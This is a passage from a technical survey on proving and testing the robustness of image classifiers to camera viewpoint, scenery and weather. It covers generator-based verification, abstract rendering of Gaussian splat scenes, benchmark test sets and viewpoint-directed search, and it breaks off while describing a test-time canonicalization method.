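The researchers took 10,000 pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, each with a known position and heading, and used them to train a *generative adversarial network*. This consists of a generator, which produces pictures, and a second network, which learns to tell them from the training pictures. Training the two against each other improves both. The generator receives the position, the heading and two numbers called *latent variables*, which account for other differences between pictures, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Most verifiers couldn't handle the generator's design, so the researchers trained a simpler network to imitate it.

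The simpler generator and the steering network together form one network with four inputs. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the lowest and highest steering angles that any values of the latent variables could produce. They then used the aircraft's equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next from each cell. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. If the error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there.

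This guarantee covers the whole aircraft, in metres and seconds, which a proof about a ball of pixel changes could not do. But the images are tiny. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists reducing them from 200 by 360 colour pixels among the simplifications that made the proof tractable. A later paper, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), uses a learned "world model" in a similar role. Its test cases are a braking car in the driving simulator CARLA and three standard toy problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

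The 2026 verification competition included three sets of problems with generators. Ladner and colleagues describe one that reuses the taxiing network and tests whether its output stays close to a linear approximation. In another, a generator produces an image of the view from a car with a second vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier has to show that another network, which estimates the distance from the image, outputs roughly the distance given to the generator. These proofs are therefore more about the generator than about any classifier. They establish that the "distance" input controls the distance shown in the image, at least as the other network estimates it. Since the two networks come from the same training process, they could share a mistake.

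The remaining set combines a classifier of handwritten digits with a generator that shears the digits so that they lean to one side. Shear has an exact formula, so the methods in the last section can handle it without a generator. The set is a reasonable test for verifiers, but engineers need generators mainly for changes that have no formula, such as rain.

### Specifications inside the classifier

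A generator that produces realistic images is a large network, and the verifier has to carry its bounds through both the generator and the classifier. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured how much this limits verification of a network that classifies photographs of faces. They took 100 pairs of images in which the head faces different ways, and tried to prove that the classification stays the same for every image a generator produces between the two. With their largest generator, the verifier proved none of the 100 properties, found counterexamples to 42 and left 58 undecided.

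Their own method leaves the generator out of the proof:

1. Cut the classifier in two at one of its later layers, where its internal numbers form a compressed description of the picture.
2. Train an extra layer that turns those numbers into a code, in such a way that similar pictures have similar codes and the calculation is reversible.
3. Compute the codes of two pictures that show the same object in different poses, and require the same answer for all the codes between them.
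4. Turn this range of codes back into internal numbers, and verify only the part of the classifier after the cut.

For the face pictures, this raised the number of proofs to between 88 and 99 out of 100, depending on the location of the cut, and each proof took less than three seconds. For a traffic-sign classifier with 92.5% accuracy, the verifier proved 96 of 100 properties and found counterexamples for the other four.

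The 96% isn't directly comparable with the result of Durand and colleagues, who proved nothing for their traffic signs, because the two specifications are very different. The homography formulas cover every camera angle in a range, whereas Hanspal and Lomuscio's specification covers the codes between two pictures, and nothing guarantees that the real views between those pictures have codes in that range. The researchers found that most of the codes were close to the path between the two pictures, but they checked only examples. The classifier also helps to define its own specification, because its early layers compute the codes. If those layers handle an unusual view of a sign badly, its code may fall outside the range, and the proof then doesn't cover that view.

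The high share of proofs also depends on limiting how the code varies. When the researchers let all the numbers in a 32-number code vary independently, they found proofs for fewer than 10% of the pictures, even for a very small range.

### What a Gaussian splat scene is

Engineers can also build a scene model from photographs of a real place. A common type is the *Gaussian splat* scene, which is made of blobs in space, sometimes as many as a million. Each blob has a position, a colour, an opacity and a shape that can be stretched or tilted. The blob is densest in the middle and fades outwards along a bell curve, or Gaussian.

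*Computer vision training dataset generation for robotic environments using Gaussian splatting* (2025) explains how software builds such a scene. The software first compares the photographs to work out each one's camera pose and the positions of some points on the surfaces. It turns each point into a blob. It then draws the scene from each photograph's camera pose, compares the drawing with the photograph, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. It repeats this process many times.

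To find the colour of one pixel from a new camera pose, a renderer takes four steps:

1. Shift and rotate all the blobs into the camera's coordinates.
2. Project each blob onto the picture, where it becomes a flat ellipse, and record its depth, which is its distance from the camera along the viewing direction.
3. Calculate how strongly each ellipse covers the pixel.
4. Sort the blobs by depth and blend their colours from front to back.

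In the third step, the coverage of blob $i$ at pixel position $u$ is

$$a_i = o_i \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(u - \mu_i)^{\top}\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,(u - \mu_i)\right)$$

where $o_i$ is the blob's opacity, $\mu_i$ is the centre of its ellipse and $\Sigma_i$ is a table of two by two numbers that describes the ellipse's width and tilt. The fourth step adds up the colours $c_i$, dimming each blob according to what lies in front of it:

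$$\text{colour} = \sum_i c_i\, a_i \prod_{j \text{ in front of } i} (1 - a_j)$$

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that performs these steps for a whole range of camera poses at once. At each step, it puts linear lower and upper bounds on the results using CROWN, the same method that verifiers use for networks. The final output is a lower and an upper bound for each pixel, which a verifier can carry through a classifier. CROWN can already handle the first two steps, but the third requires inverting $\Sigma_i$ and the fourth requires sorting, and both make ordinary bounds far too wide.

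### Inverting a matrix without losing the bounds

The textbook formula for inverting a two-by-two table divides each entry by a quantity called the determinant. Suppose the table has $p$ and $q$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and both numbers lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The first entry of the inverse is $q/(pq)$, which equals $1/p$ and lies between 0.83 and 1.25. But a program that calculates separate ranges for $q$ and $pq$ and then divides them gets 0.56 to 1.88, because it treats the two $q$s as if they could differ. The problem is worse when the table describes a very thin ellipse, because the determinant is then close to zero and a small uncertainty in it makes the calculated range enormous.

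Li and colleagues avoid most of the division by starting from a table in the middle of the range, whose inverse they can calculate exactly. They then add corrections for the difference. With single numbers, the idea is that

$$\frac{1}{1+\delta} = 1 - \delta + \delta^2 - \dots$$

If $\delta$ is at most 0.2 in size and the program keeps only the terms $1 - \delta$, the error is at most $0.2^2/0.8 = 0.05$. Widening the bounds by that much on each side keeps them sound, and the same series works for tables of numbers. An extended version of *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the textbook formula produces bounds with a total width of 1.22 and the series produces 0.70. Random sampling gives 0.66, so little room for improvement remains.

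### Blending without sorting

Sorting can make the calculated brightness range too wide when the depths are uncertain. Suppose two white blobs cover a pixel with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5, and the second is always one metre behind the first. The pixel's brightness is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the camera's position is uncertain by a metre in either direction, the possible depths of the two blobs overlap. A program that uses only these ranges can't determine which blob is in front, so it allows either strength in either place. It therefore includes impossible cases in which the same blob occupies both places, and calculates a brightness range of 0.75 to 0.96. With many blobs of different colours, the upper limit can be white even though no camera would see white there.

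The solution is to compare the blobs in pairs. With $d_i$ for the depth of blob $i$, the formula becomes

$$\text{colour} = \sum_i c_i\, a_i \prod_j \left(1 - a_j\,[\,d_j < d_i\,]\right)$$

where the square bracket is 1 if blob $j$ is nearer than blob $i$ and 0 otherwise. For any single camera pose this gives the same colour as sorting. For a range of poses, the program can work with the difference between two depths. In the example that difference is always one metre, so the brackets are certain and the result is exactly 0.9.

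The extended version also covers *neural radiance fields*, or NeRFs, in which a network gives the colour and opacity at any point in space. The points along a line of sight have a fixed order, so the program can blend them from back to front and use each opacity only once. In an example with five points, this bounds the brightness between 0.826 and 0.926. The usual formula gives wider bounds of 0.780 to 1.029. In 10,000 random trials, the brightness ranged from 0.831 to 0.922.

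### A full circle around an aeroplane

Ji and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes. A virtual camera circled a reconstructed object at a fixed distance and height. They divided the circle into short intervals and tried to prove, for each interval, that the classifier names the object correctly from every angle in it. They also ran the classifier on sample views from the intervals.

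| Object and scene model | Intervals | Width of each | No error in samples | Proved | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, splat | 62,832 | 0.006 degrees | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19.0 |
| Car, splat | 62,832 | 0.006 degrees | 96.3% | 76.7% | 14.7 |
| Lorry, splat | 62,832 | 0.006 degrees | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16.1 |
| Aeroplane, NeRF | 3,142 | 0.11 degrees | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 |
| Car, NeRF | 3,142 | 0.11 degrees | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2.0 |

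The proofs show that the classifier is right throughout at least 74.5% of the intervals around the splat aeroplane, and the samples show that it makes a mistake somewhere in at least 4% of them. The remaining 21.5% are unresolved. The classifier is probably right throughout many of these too, because the method calculates separate bounds for each pixel, which makes the bounds loose. The low figures for the NeRF aeroplane may be due more to the viewpoint than to the type of scene model, since that camera looked down from 36 metres instead of 10.

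These results are much stronger than those for MetaRoom, where a proof covered about 0.0005 degrees. They also cover solid objects that hide parts of themselves as the camera moves, which no homography can describe. But the circle varies only one of the six numbers in a camera pose. Each interval took about one second, so also dividing the camera's height just as finely would take more than a century on the same computer.

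### What the scene model leaves out

All these proofs cover only pictures that $g$ can generate. If the engineers use a scene model without fog, the proof covers no foggy pictures, but the verifier still returns "proved", just as it would for a classifier that handles fog perfectly. The same is true of a sticker on the sign or a type of van that is missing from the simulator's library. Katz and colleagues trained their generator on a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway and left other weather and times of day to future work. A reconstruction shows one place, normally in the light of the day when the photographs were taken, so a proof about a stop sign at one junction doesn't cover the sign at the next.

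A scene model can also have a fog setting that barely changes the picture, perhaps because the training pictures contained little fog. Hanspal and Lomuscio warn that the verifier might then prove that the classifier is invariant to the "fog" setting, even though the classifier would fail in real fog. In the extreme case, $g$ draws the same clear stop sign whatever the settings are, and one correct answer from the classifier proves the whole specification.

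Katz and colleagues found such a case when they trained two versions of their simpler generator. One version seemed to draw the runway only as it looks between two dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would have left out the dashes. For each training picture, they used a verifier to find the closest picture that each version could draw. The faulty version's matches were clearly worse. The worst match from the version they kept had the edge of the runway at a slightly wrong angle.

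The training pictures came from X-Plane, so this comparison shows how well the generator imitates X-Plane, not how well either imitates a real runway.

Generators can also produce unrealistic pictures. The taxiing generator often produced pictures with artefacts when the latent variables were close to their limits of −1 and 1. The researchers therefore narrowed the limits to −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36% of the possible combinations. They report that this hardly affected how closely the generator could match the training pictures. Excluding unrealistic pictures is sensible, but someone has to check that the excluded range doesn't also contain realistic pictures on which the network fails.

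### Adding a margin for error

Engineers could allow for an imperfect scene model by proving that the classifier is right for every picture within some distance of a picture that $g$ can generate, and then measuring how often real photographs fall within that distance. Katz and colleagues mention combining their generator with pixel noise as future work.

The distance would probably have to be large. *FlexSplat* (2026) builds splat scenes from a few pictures and tests them on views not used in the reconstruction. With four pictures per object, its average score over 250 objects is 29.73 decibels, or a typical error of about 8 brightness steps per pixel on the scale from 0 to 255. With random errors of 5 degrees added to the estimated camera directions, the score fell to 27.64 decibels, or about 11 steps. Scenes built from many more photographs can be more accurate. But a ball has to allow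 for the largest error in any pixel, and errors tend to be largest at the edges of objects.

Even a cap of 8 steps leads to low certified accuracy on networks that researchers train specifically for verification, without any camera movement.

### Validating the assumption

Supporters of scene models can reply that the assumption is at least explicit. Anyone can see that fog is missing from the list of settings, and can compare the model's pictures with new photographs. It is often much harder to tell which conditions an ordinary test set covers.

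Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, make such a comparison part of the guarantee. Instead of modelling pictures, they model the mistakes that a vision system makes. For each true position of a vehicle, for example, they use data to calculate a range for the probability of each possible estimate. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour that these ranges allow, written $1 - \beta$. Finally, the researchers collect data in the new environment where the system will work, and calculate how likely it is that the error rates there also lie within the ranges. If that probability is $1 - \gamma$, the result is a guarantee with two levels:

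$$\Pr\left[\,\Pr(\text{safe}) \ge 1 - \beta\,\right] \ge 1 - \gamma$$

The researchers tested this method on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target despite noisy estimates of its position. In four trials in the original environment, the confidence $1 - \gamma$ was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten trials with a strong bias in the estimates, the confidence was zero. The method can therefore detect large changes. The researchers left out smaller changes because they couldn't establish whether those fell outside the model, so the trials show little about how well the method works under a gradual change such as light rain.

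The guarantee was also cautious. The vehicle reached its target in every trial in the original environment, while the model checker could guarantee only a 58% probability of success. However, the confidence figures are medians over all the vehicle's positions, so the model may fit less well at up to half of them. Peper and colleagues chose the median because some positions had too little data for a useful worst-case figure.

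Their approach makes the assumption testable, but the test uses samples from the new environment. Engineers who validate a scene model this way can't be more confident about the road than those samples allow, however rigorous the proof about $g$. The proof is still better than testing with the same scene model, because it also covers the angles between the ones a test would try. Testing with real photographs leaves those angles unchecked but doesn't depend on a scene model.

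Reconstructed scenes have not yet been validated against the real world. Ji and colleagues assume that the reconstruction matches reality, and Peper and colleagues call it an open question whether NeRFs and splats are sound models of the real world.

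## Measuring robustness to viewpoint and scene with test images

Engineers who test a classifier on photographs do not need a scene model, but they still have to decide which photographs to take and how to count the mistakes.

### Four ways to count mistakes

Suppose a tester photographs four signs in five conditions each and records the classifier's answers. Mistakes are in bold.

| Sign | Front | From the left | From the right | Dusk | Rain |
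|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| No entry | no entry | no entry | no entry | no entry | **stop** |
| Give way | give way | **stop** | **no entry** | **stop** | give way |
| Limit 30 | **limit 80** | **limit 80** | **limit 80** | **limit 80** | **limit 80** |

The classifier gets 11 of the 20 pictures right, so its *average accuracy* is 55%. If the front views are the standard test set, the *drop* in accuracy is 25 percentage points, from 75% on those views to 50% in the other conditions. *Worst-view accuracy* is the share of signs that the classifier gets right in every picture. It is 25%, because only the stop sign is always classified correctly. *Consistency* is the share of signs that get the same answer in every picture, right or wrong. It is 50%, because the speed limit sign also gets the same answer every time, although the classifier misreads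 it as 80.

In symbols, with $x_{iv}$ for the picture of object $i$ in view $v$, $y_i$ for its correct class, $N$ objects and $k$ views:

$$\text{worst-view accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_{v}\,[F(x_{iv}) = y_i], \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\,[F(x_{i1}) = \dots = F(x_{ik})]$$

A square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

Breaking the results down by condition doesn't reveal the low worst-view accuracy. The classifier is right on half of the signs in each of the four harder conditions, but it misreads some signs in rain and others at dusk. Adding a view can only lower worst-view accuracy or leave it unchanged, so comparing a score over 12 views with one over 72 makes little sense.

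### A new sample of the same kind

The standard test for classifiers is ImageNet, a collection of over a million web photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original collection process. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals, gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions, and kept 10,000 images. The accuracy of the best network of the time fell from 82.9% on the old test set to 72.2% on the new one. Most other networks lost 11 to 14 percentage points.

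Chance can't explain this, because the sampling error for 10,000 pictures is about one point. Another suspect was overuse. Researchers had tuned their networks against the same test pictures for years, so the networks might have fitted those pictures in particular. In that case the newest networks, which had gone through the most tuning, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the older ones. Across all the networks, the new accuracy followed a straight line:

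$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

The remaining explanation is that the new pictures were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues filled the test set with only the easiest candidate pictures, the networks almost exactly matched their original scores. So a detail of how people clean a dataset can change the result by about 11 points. Engineers make the same sort of choice when they throw out blurred photographs of signs as unreadable.

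ImageNetV2 checks the test procedure more than it checks invariance. People who post pictures on Flickr pick a good angle and decent light, so a second sample from Flickr is biased toward the same angles and lighting as the first.

### Photographs with a controlled viewpoint

In 2019, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues published *ObjectNet*, a test set of 50,000 pictures with randomized viewpoints and scenes. They paid people to take pictures in their own homes, with random instructions for which object to use, how to turn it, where to put it and where to hold the camera. A chair might end up on its side on a bed. Of the 313 classes in ObjectNet, 113 also occur in ImageNet. On those shared classes, networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

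Not all of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet comes from rotation and viewpoint. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) notes that ImageNet pictures often show one isolated object, while ObjectNet pictures contain several. If a teapot stands on a table and the classifier answers "table", the test counts that answer as a mistake even though the picture shows a table. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) therefore recommends labelling every object in a picture, and *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) adds boxes around the intended object.

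When researchers asked people to name the objects in pictures like ObjectNet's, they were right about 95% of the time. ObjectNet's pictures were also all taken indoors, so they don't show rain, headlights or signs 200 metres away.

### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) changed only the backgrounds of images. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, cut out the objects with an image-editing algorithm and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one version, each background came from another picture of the same class, so a bird might appear against the sky from a different bird picture. In another, it came from a random class. Both versions have the same ragged edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them shows how much the classifier relies on the background.

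A ResNet-50, a common medium-sized network, had an accuracy of 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones, a gap of 6 points. Across five networks with ordinary ImageNet training, the gap ranged from 6 to 14 points. The same ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the untouched pictures. Comparing the two pasted versions matters because a tester who compared random backgrounds with untouched pictures would have reported a 20-point drop and attributed all of it to the background. About 14 of those points were already lost when the new background came from the right class, perhaps because of the ragged edges.

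Some dependence on background is reasonable, because a blurry shape in the sky is more likely to be a bird than a fish. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on backgrounds alone, with the object blacked out or covered, and these networks classified roughly 40 to 50% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. For a stop sign, though, the engineers don't want the classification to depend on the background at all.

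### Synthetic changes of graded severity

A program can also damage ordinary test pictures in controlled steps. The best-known collection of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and loss of contrast, at five levels of severity each. Its usual score compares a classifier's share of errors $E$ with that of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

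$$\text{mean corruption error} = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}$$

Here $c$ is the kind of damage and $s$ is its level. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. The division stops the hardest kinds of damage from dominating the average.

The levels let engineers find the point at which a classifier starts to fail, which a collection of found photographs rarely does. But "fog, level 3" doesn't correspond to any visibility in metres, so the result is hard to turn into a rule about when a car may drive. The simulated damage also ignores the shape of the scene. Real fog hides distant signs much more than near ones, but a program that has only the flat picture can't tell which signs are distant. A 3D version, which Kar and colleagues published in 2022, first estimates the distance of every pixel. It can then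 thicken the fog with distance, or blur near objects more than far ones when the simulated camera moves, but it still can't show surfaces that weren't visible in the original photograph.

The mechanic's badly refitted camera needs a different synthetic test. Many cars combine several cameras into one map of their surroundings, and the software uses each camera's recorded pose (its position and orientation) to match pixels to places on the map. In *NCGR*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) added errors to the recorded poses without changing the pictures. With errors in five cameras, a widely used detector scored 28.00% on a standard combined measure of detection quality. A version that learns to correct the misplaced points scored 39.69%, and it did about as well as the original when the poses were right. These systems are detectors, not classifiers, but the results suggest that a misaligned camera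 could cause trouble even if the sign classifier is perfectly invariant, because the software around it may look for the sign in the wrong place.

### Many views of one object

The tests so far score each picture on its own, so they don't show whether a classifier gives the same answer for the same object from different sides. Testing this requires several views of each object. CO3D contains 1.5 million frames from videos of roughly 19,000 real objects in 50 everyday categories, including stop signs. However, each video covers only the views along the path chosen by the person filming with a phone, and the light hardly changes during a video.

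A tester can render an object from any view. The household-object renders from the first section show each object every 5 degrees, but *Not all Views are Created Equal* reports that their camera height and lighting also vary at random. If a classifier's answer changes between two neighbouring pictures, the 5-degree change in view may not be the cause. To find out which setting caused a mistake, the tester has to keep the others fixed.

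*Objaverse* (2022) introduced a library of 818,000 3D models. Its robustness test used a labelled subset of these objects, each rendered from 12 random orientations on a plain background. CLIP-type networks had to assign each picture to one of about 1,200 categories. The largest network classified 32.3% of the pictures correctly, and it classified 50.1% of the objects correctly from at least one of the 12 orientations.

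These two figures limit the worst-view accuracy, which the paper doesn't give. The objects that the network ever recognized make up 50.1%, and each contributes at least one correct picture in 12. If a share $a$ of all objects was right from every orientation, then

$$a + \frac{0.501 - a}{12} \le 0.323$$

so $a$ is at most about 31%. The true value could be far lower. Dividing the two figures also shows that, for an object it could recognize at all, the network was right from about 64% of orientations. For the smallest network in the comparison, a ResNet-50, that share was 49%. Some of the low scores probably come from the labels, since a later team found misleading and overlapping ones in the same subset and removed those objects.

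Engineers can reconstruct a particular street to test a classifier on it. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) used reconstruction to study stickers that an attacker puts on an object to fool a classifier or detector. They rebuilt 59 CO3D scenes and 28 street scenes as Gaussian splats, with the sticker in place, and varied the distance and camera angle. Stickers that worked from the attacker's chosen viewpoint often failed from nearby ones.

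They also compared the reconstructions with photographs of real stickers in seven scenes. The stickers' success rates in the reconstructions and the photographs agreed to 99.30%, compared with 93.54% for the simpler method of warping a flat sticker and pasting it into a picture. The simpler method predicted frequent success close up and at a slant, where the real stickers almost never worked. The reconstructions' closer agreement is encouraging for tests in reconstructed scenes, but it doesn't make such scenes a sound basis for proof, because overall rates can agree while individual pictures differ.

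### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Most of the drops above come from networks that are years out of date. Many current systems start from a *vision encoder*, a large network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Engineers can use the encoder for *zero-shot* classification, which needs no further training, by comparing the picture's list with the lists for the class names, as CLIP does. They can also train one extra layer, a *linear probe*, on labelled ImageNet pictures and leave the encoder unchanged.

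*MoE-ViE* (2026) gives zero-shot scores for Meta's Perception Encoder, or PE-core. The largest version gets 85.4% on ImageNet, 80.2% on ImageNetV2 and 88.2% on ObjectNet. *IronViT* (2026), from September, compared it with newer encoders and found that PE-core and Google's SigLIP 2 still had the best zero-shot averages over ImageNet and four shifted versions of it. *DINOv3* (2025) tested the same encoders and several others with linear probes:

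| Encoder with linear probe | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-core | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 33.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 66.4% | 24.1 |

The ImageNetV2 gap has narrowed from 10.7 points for the best network of 2019 to 7.7 for PE-core with a probe and 5.2 without. Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the narrowing. A network on the straight line from 2019 with 85.4% on ImageNet would get about 74.6% on the new pictures, but PE-core without a probe gets 80.2%. The gap may never reach zero, because the new pictures are a little harder.

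Results on ObjectNet have changed far more. With a probe, PE-core scores about 9 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while the networks of the 2010s scored 40 to 45 points lower. Zero-shot, PE-core does better on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Its two ObjectNet scores differ by 8 points but use the same encoder, so the difference must have to do with how people turn the encoder into a classifier. A probe trained on ImageNet may learn ImageNet's usual angles and backgrounds. The two tests may also use different lists of classes, and a shorter list makes the task easier.

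DINOv3 scores 19.6 on ImageNet-C. If this is mean corruption error, DINOv3 makes about a fifth as many errors as AlexNet. ImageNet-C applies its corruptions without accounting for depth, so the score doesn't measure how well DINOv3 classifies images with fog that thickens with distance.

The closed gap warrants caution for two reasons. Encoders learn from billions of web pictures, including many of odd angles and cluttered rooms, so ObjectNet may no longer be much of a distribution shift for them. Their improvement is real, but it is little evidence of robustness to conditions that are rare on the web. Some test pictures may also be in the training data. Barbu and colleagues foresaw this and put a one-pixel red border around every picture so that people can search for copies.

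A car's computer may also not have room for a network with 1.9 billion adjustable numbers. The smallest PE-core, which has 0.1 billion, gets 78.4% on ImageNet and 71.9% on ObjectNet, so it still has a gap of 6.5 points.

Unusual viewpoints are still a problem on other tasks. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested encoders on marking out objects in pictures taken at increasing angles from the reference views, and their performance declined as the angle grew. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, on judging how far along a task is by comparing a picture with a demonstration. Most models did substantially worse when the two came from different viewpoints. GPT-5's error rose from 14.6 to 20.5 on the paper's scale, though it put the steps in order just as well.

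The strongest multimodal models of late 2026 do much better than most, but they also lose accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. In *AdaLoop* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got 92.6% on the familiar versions of 24 synthetic visual tasks, such as folding shapes and matching 3D views, and 80.6% on the unfamiliar versions. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%. "Familiar" refers to the data used to train *AdaLoop*'s own models. The commercial models were not given that training, so the unfamiliar versions may simply be harder. The tasks are also puzzles rather than object recognition, so these figures are not error rates for recognizing objects such as stop signs.

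### Searching for the worst view

All of these tests choose their pictures without looking at the classifier's answers. A *directed search* uses the answers to decide where to look next. Dong (2022), in *ViewFool*, with five co-authors, applied this to camera poses. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes an improved version:

1. Reconstruct an object as a neural radiance field, so that a program can draw it from any pose.
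2. Start with a broad spread of poses.
3. Draw about 100 poses from the spread, render a picture for each and measure how badly the classifier does.
4. Shift the spread towards the poses with the largest errors, and repeat, for instance 50 times.

The search needs only the classifier's output, not its weights. ViewFool describes the spread of viewpoints with a single bell curve, so it finds one bad region. The improved version uses several curves and can find several bad regions at once. Both add a term that rewards a wide spread, which makes the failures more likely to occur with the real object too, since a single bad pose might depend on a flaw in the reconstruction.

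ViewFool finds many more failures than random search does. For a network called Swin-B, random search produced misclassified pictures 19.88% of the time and ViewFool 73.85%. For a ResNet-50, the figures were 64.12% and 91.50%. ViewFool found bad views for both networks, but random views alone make Swin-B look about three times as reliable as the ResNet-50.

Tests that vary the background give similar results. In Xiao and colleagues' test, a typical network correctly classified about three quarters of objects on random backgrounds, but for 87.5% of objects they found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead. A single picture of an insect's surroundings, used as the background, made the network label up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

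Like the results for searched viewpoints in the first section, a success rate of 73.85% does not measure how often the classifier would fail on the road. Suppose the classifier fails on 1% of the poses that a car will meet. A hundred random poses would include at least one failure about 63% of the time, and a good search would find one almost every time. Engineers could not infer the 1% figure from either result. To estimate it, they need to know how often each pose comes up, which the sampling methods in the next section address.

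A search that finds no bad camera pose doesn't prove that none exists. The search works because the classifier's scores usually get worse as the camera approaches a bad pose, which gives it a slope to follow. If the answer flips only in a very narrow range of angles, with normal scores on either side, there may be no slope, and the search will miss it. A sound verifier would not report a proof of robustness in that case.

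Engineers can map the conditions under which a classifier fails, rather than report only an average or a single worst case. Yuan and Zhang report the distances and angles at which a sticker works in each scene, and the same kind of map would show where a classifier misreads an ordinary sign. If a mistake occurs only beyond 60 degrees, for example, an engineer can ignore the classifier's answer at those angles.

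### Testing without labels

*Metamorphic testing* is an old software engineering method for testing programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, runs the program on both versions and compares the outputs. For a classifier, the predictable effect is usually no change. If the classifier gives different answers for a picture and a slightly darker copy, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can detect this without labelling either picture.

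This measures consistency on pairs. VeriVis, described earlier, checks every picture in a finite list and so gets a proof, whereas a metamorphic test checks only some of the pairs. But a metamorphic test is much easier to run. As a car approaches a sign, its camera takes hundreds of pictures of it, so engineers can search recordings of ordinary drives for signs that the classifier labeled differently along the way.

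The classifier would pass a metamorphic test on the speed-limit sign in the first table, because it misreads the sign the same way every time. The tester also has to be right that the change leaves the sign's meaning intact, and a quarter turn changes the meaning of a "keep right" sign. Metamorphic tests can use directed search to choose the changes, with the same limits as before.

### Training on more views

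The natural remedy for a classifier that fails from certain angles is to train it on those angles. *RotationNet* (2016) gives an early example. A network trained on 3D models in a standard position correctly classified 90% of test models in that position and 38% of randomly rotated ones. Training on randomly rotated models raised accuracy on the rotated test models to 73%.

*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* compared random extra views with the views its search found. The researchers made 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 ImageNet classes, set aside a tenth of the objects for testing, and continued training each network on a mix of rendered views and ordinary ImageNet pictures. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50.

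| Extra training | ImageNet (100 classes) | Worst views of renders | ObjectNet | CO3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.60% | 8.98% | 35.92% | 64.68% |
| Random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 36.02% | 64.90% |
| Searched views | 85.70% | 59.61% | 37.39% | 66.04% |

Training on views found by search raised accuracy on the worst views of rendered objects by about 51 percentage points, twice the gain from training on random views, without lowering accuracy on ordinary pictures. It added about 1.5 points on photographs from ObjectNet and 1.4 on those from CO3D. A vision transformer started higher on the renders and gained even more, rising from 29.10% to 83.13%.

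The small gain on photographs has at least two possible explanations. Nine hundred synthetic objects may be too few, or too unlike real ones, to teach a network much about real chairs and teapots. The photographs may also contain few of the extreme angles on which the extra training helps. Results on MIRO, another multi-view collection, give some support to the second explanation, since accuracy there rose by about 8 points. In either case, an engineer who saw only the rendered results would greatly overestimate the gain on photographs.

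Xiao and colleagues report that training on random backgrounds raised accuracy by 17.3 points on images with randomly pasted backgrounds but lowered it on the original images, where the background is a useful clue.

Larger encoders trained on more data have improved ObjectNet accuracy more than any of these targeted remedies. Accuracy with a probe rose from 66.4% for DINOv2 to 79.0% for DINOv3. The largest PE-core's zero-shot score was 16 points higher than the smallest's on ObjectNet and 7 points higher on ImageNet, though the largest version also takes higher-resolution images.

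Engineers can also add views without retraining the network by giving it more reference pictures to compare with a new photograph. In *Classifying Novel 3D-Printed Objects without Retraining* (2026), a program renders these pictures of each printed part from its design file. Using more renders per part improved accuracy, but going beyond 16 helped little. Renders from two camera heights worked better than the same number from one height.

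### Correcting the view at test time

Instead of teaching the network about odd angles, a program can turn the object to a normal angle before the network classifies it. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, call their version FoCAL. For a change of viewpoint, it works as follows:

1. A generator called TRELLIS builds a 3D object from the single input picture and draws it from many sides, 30 degrees apart.
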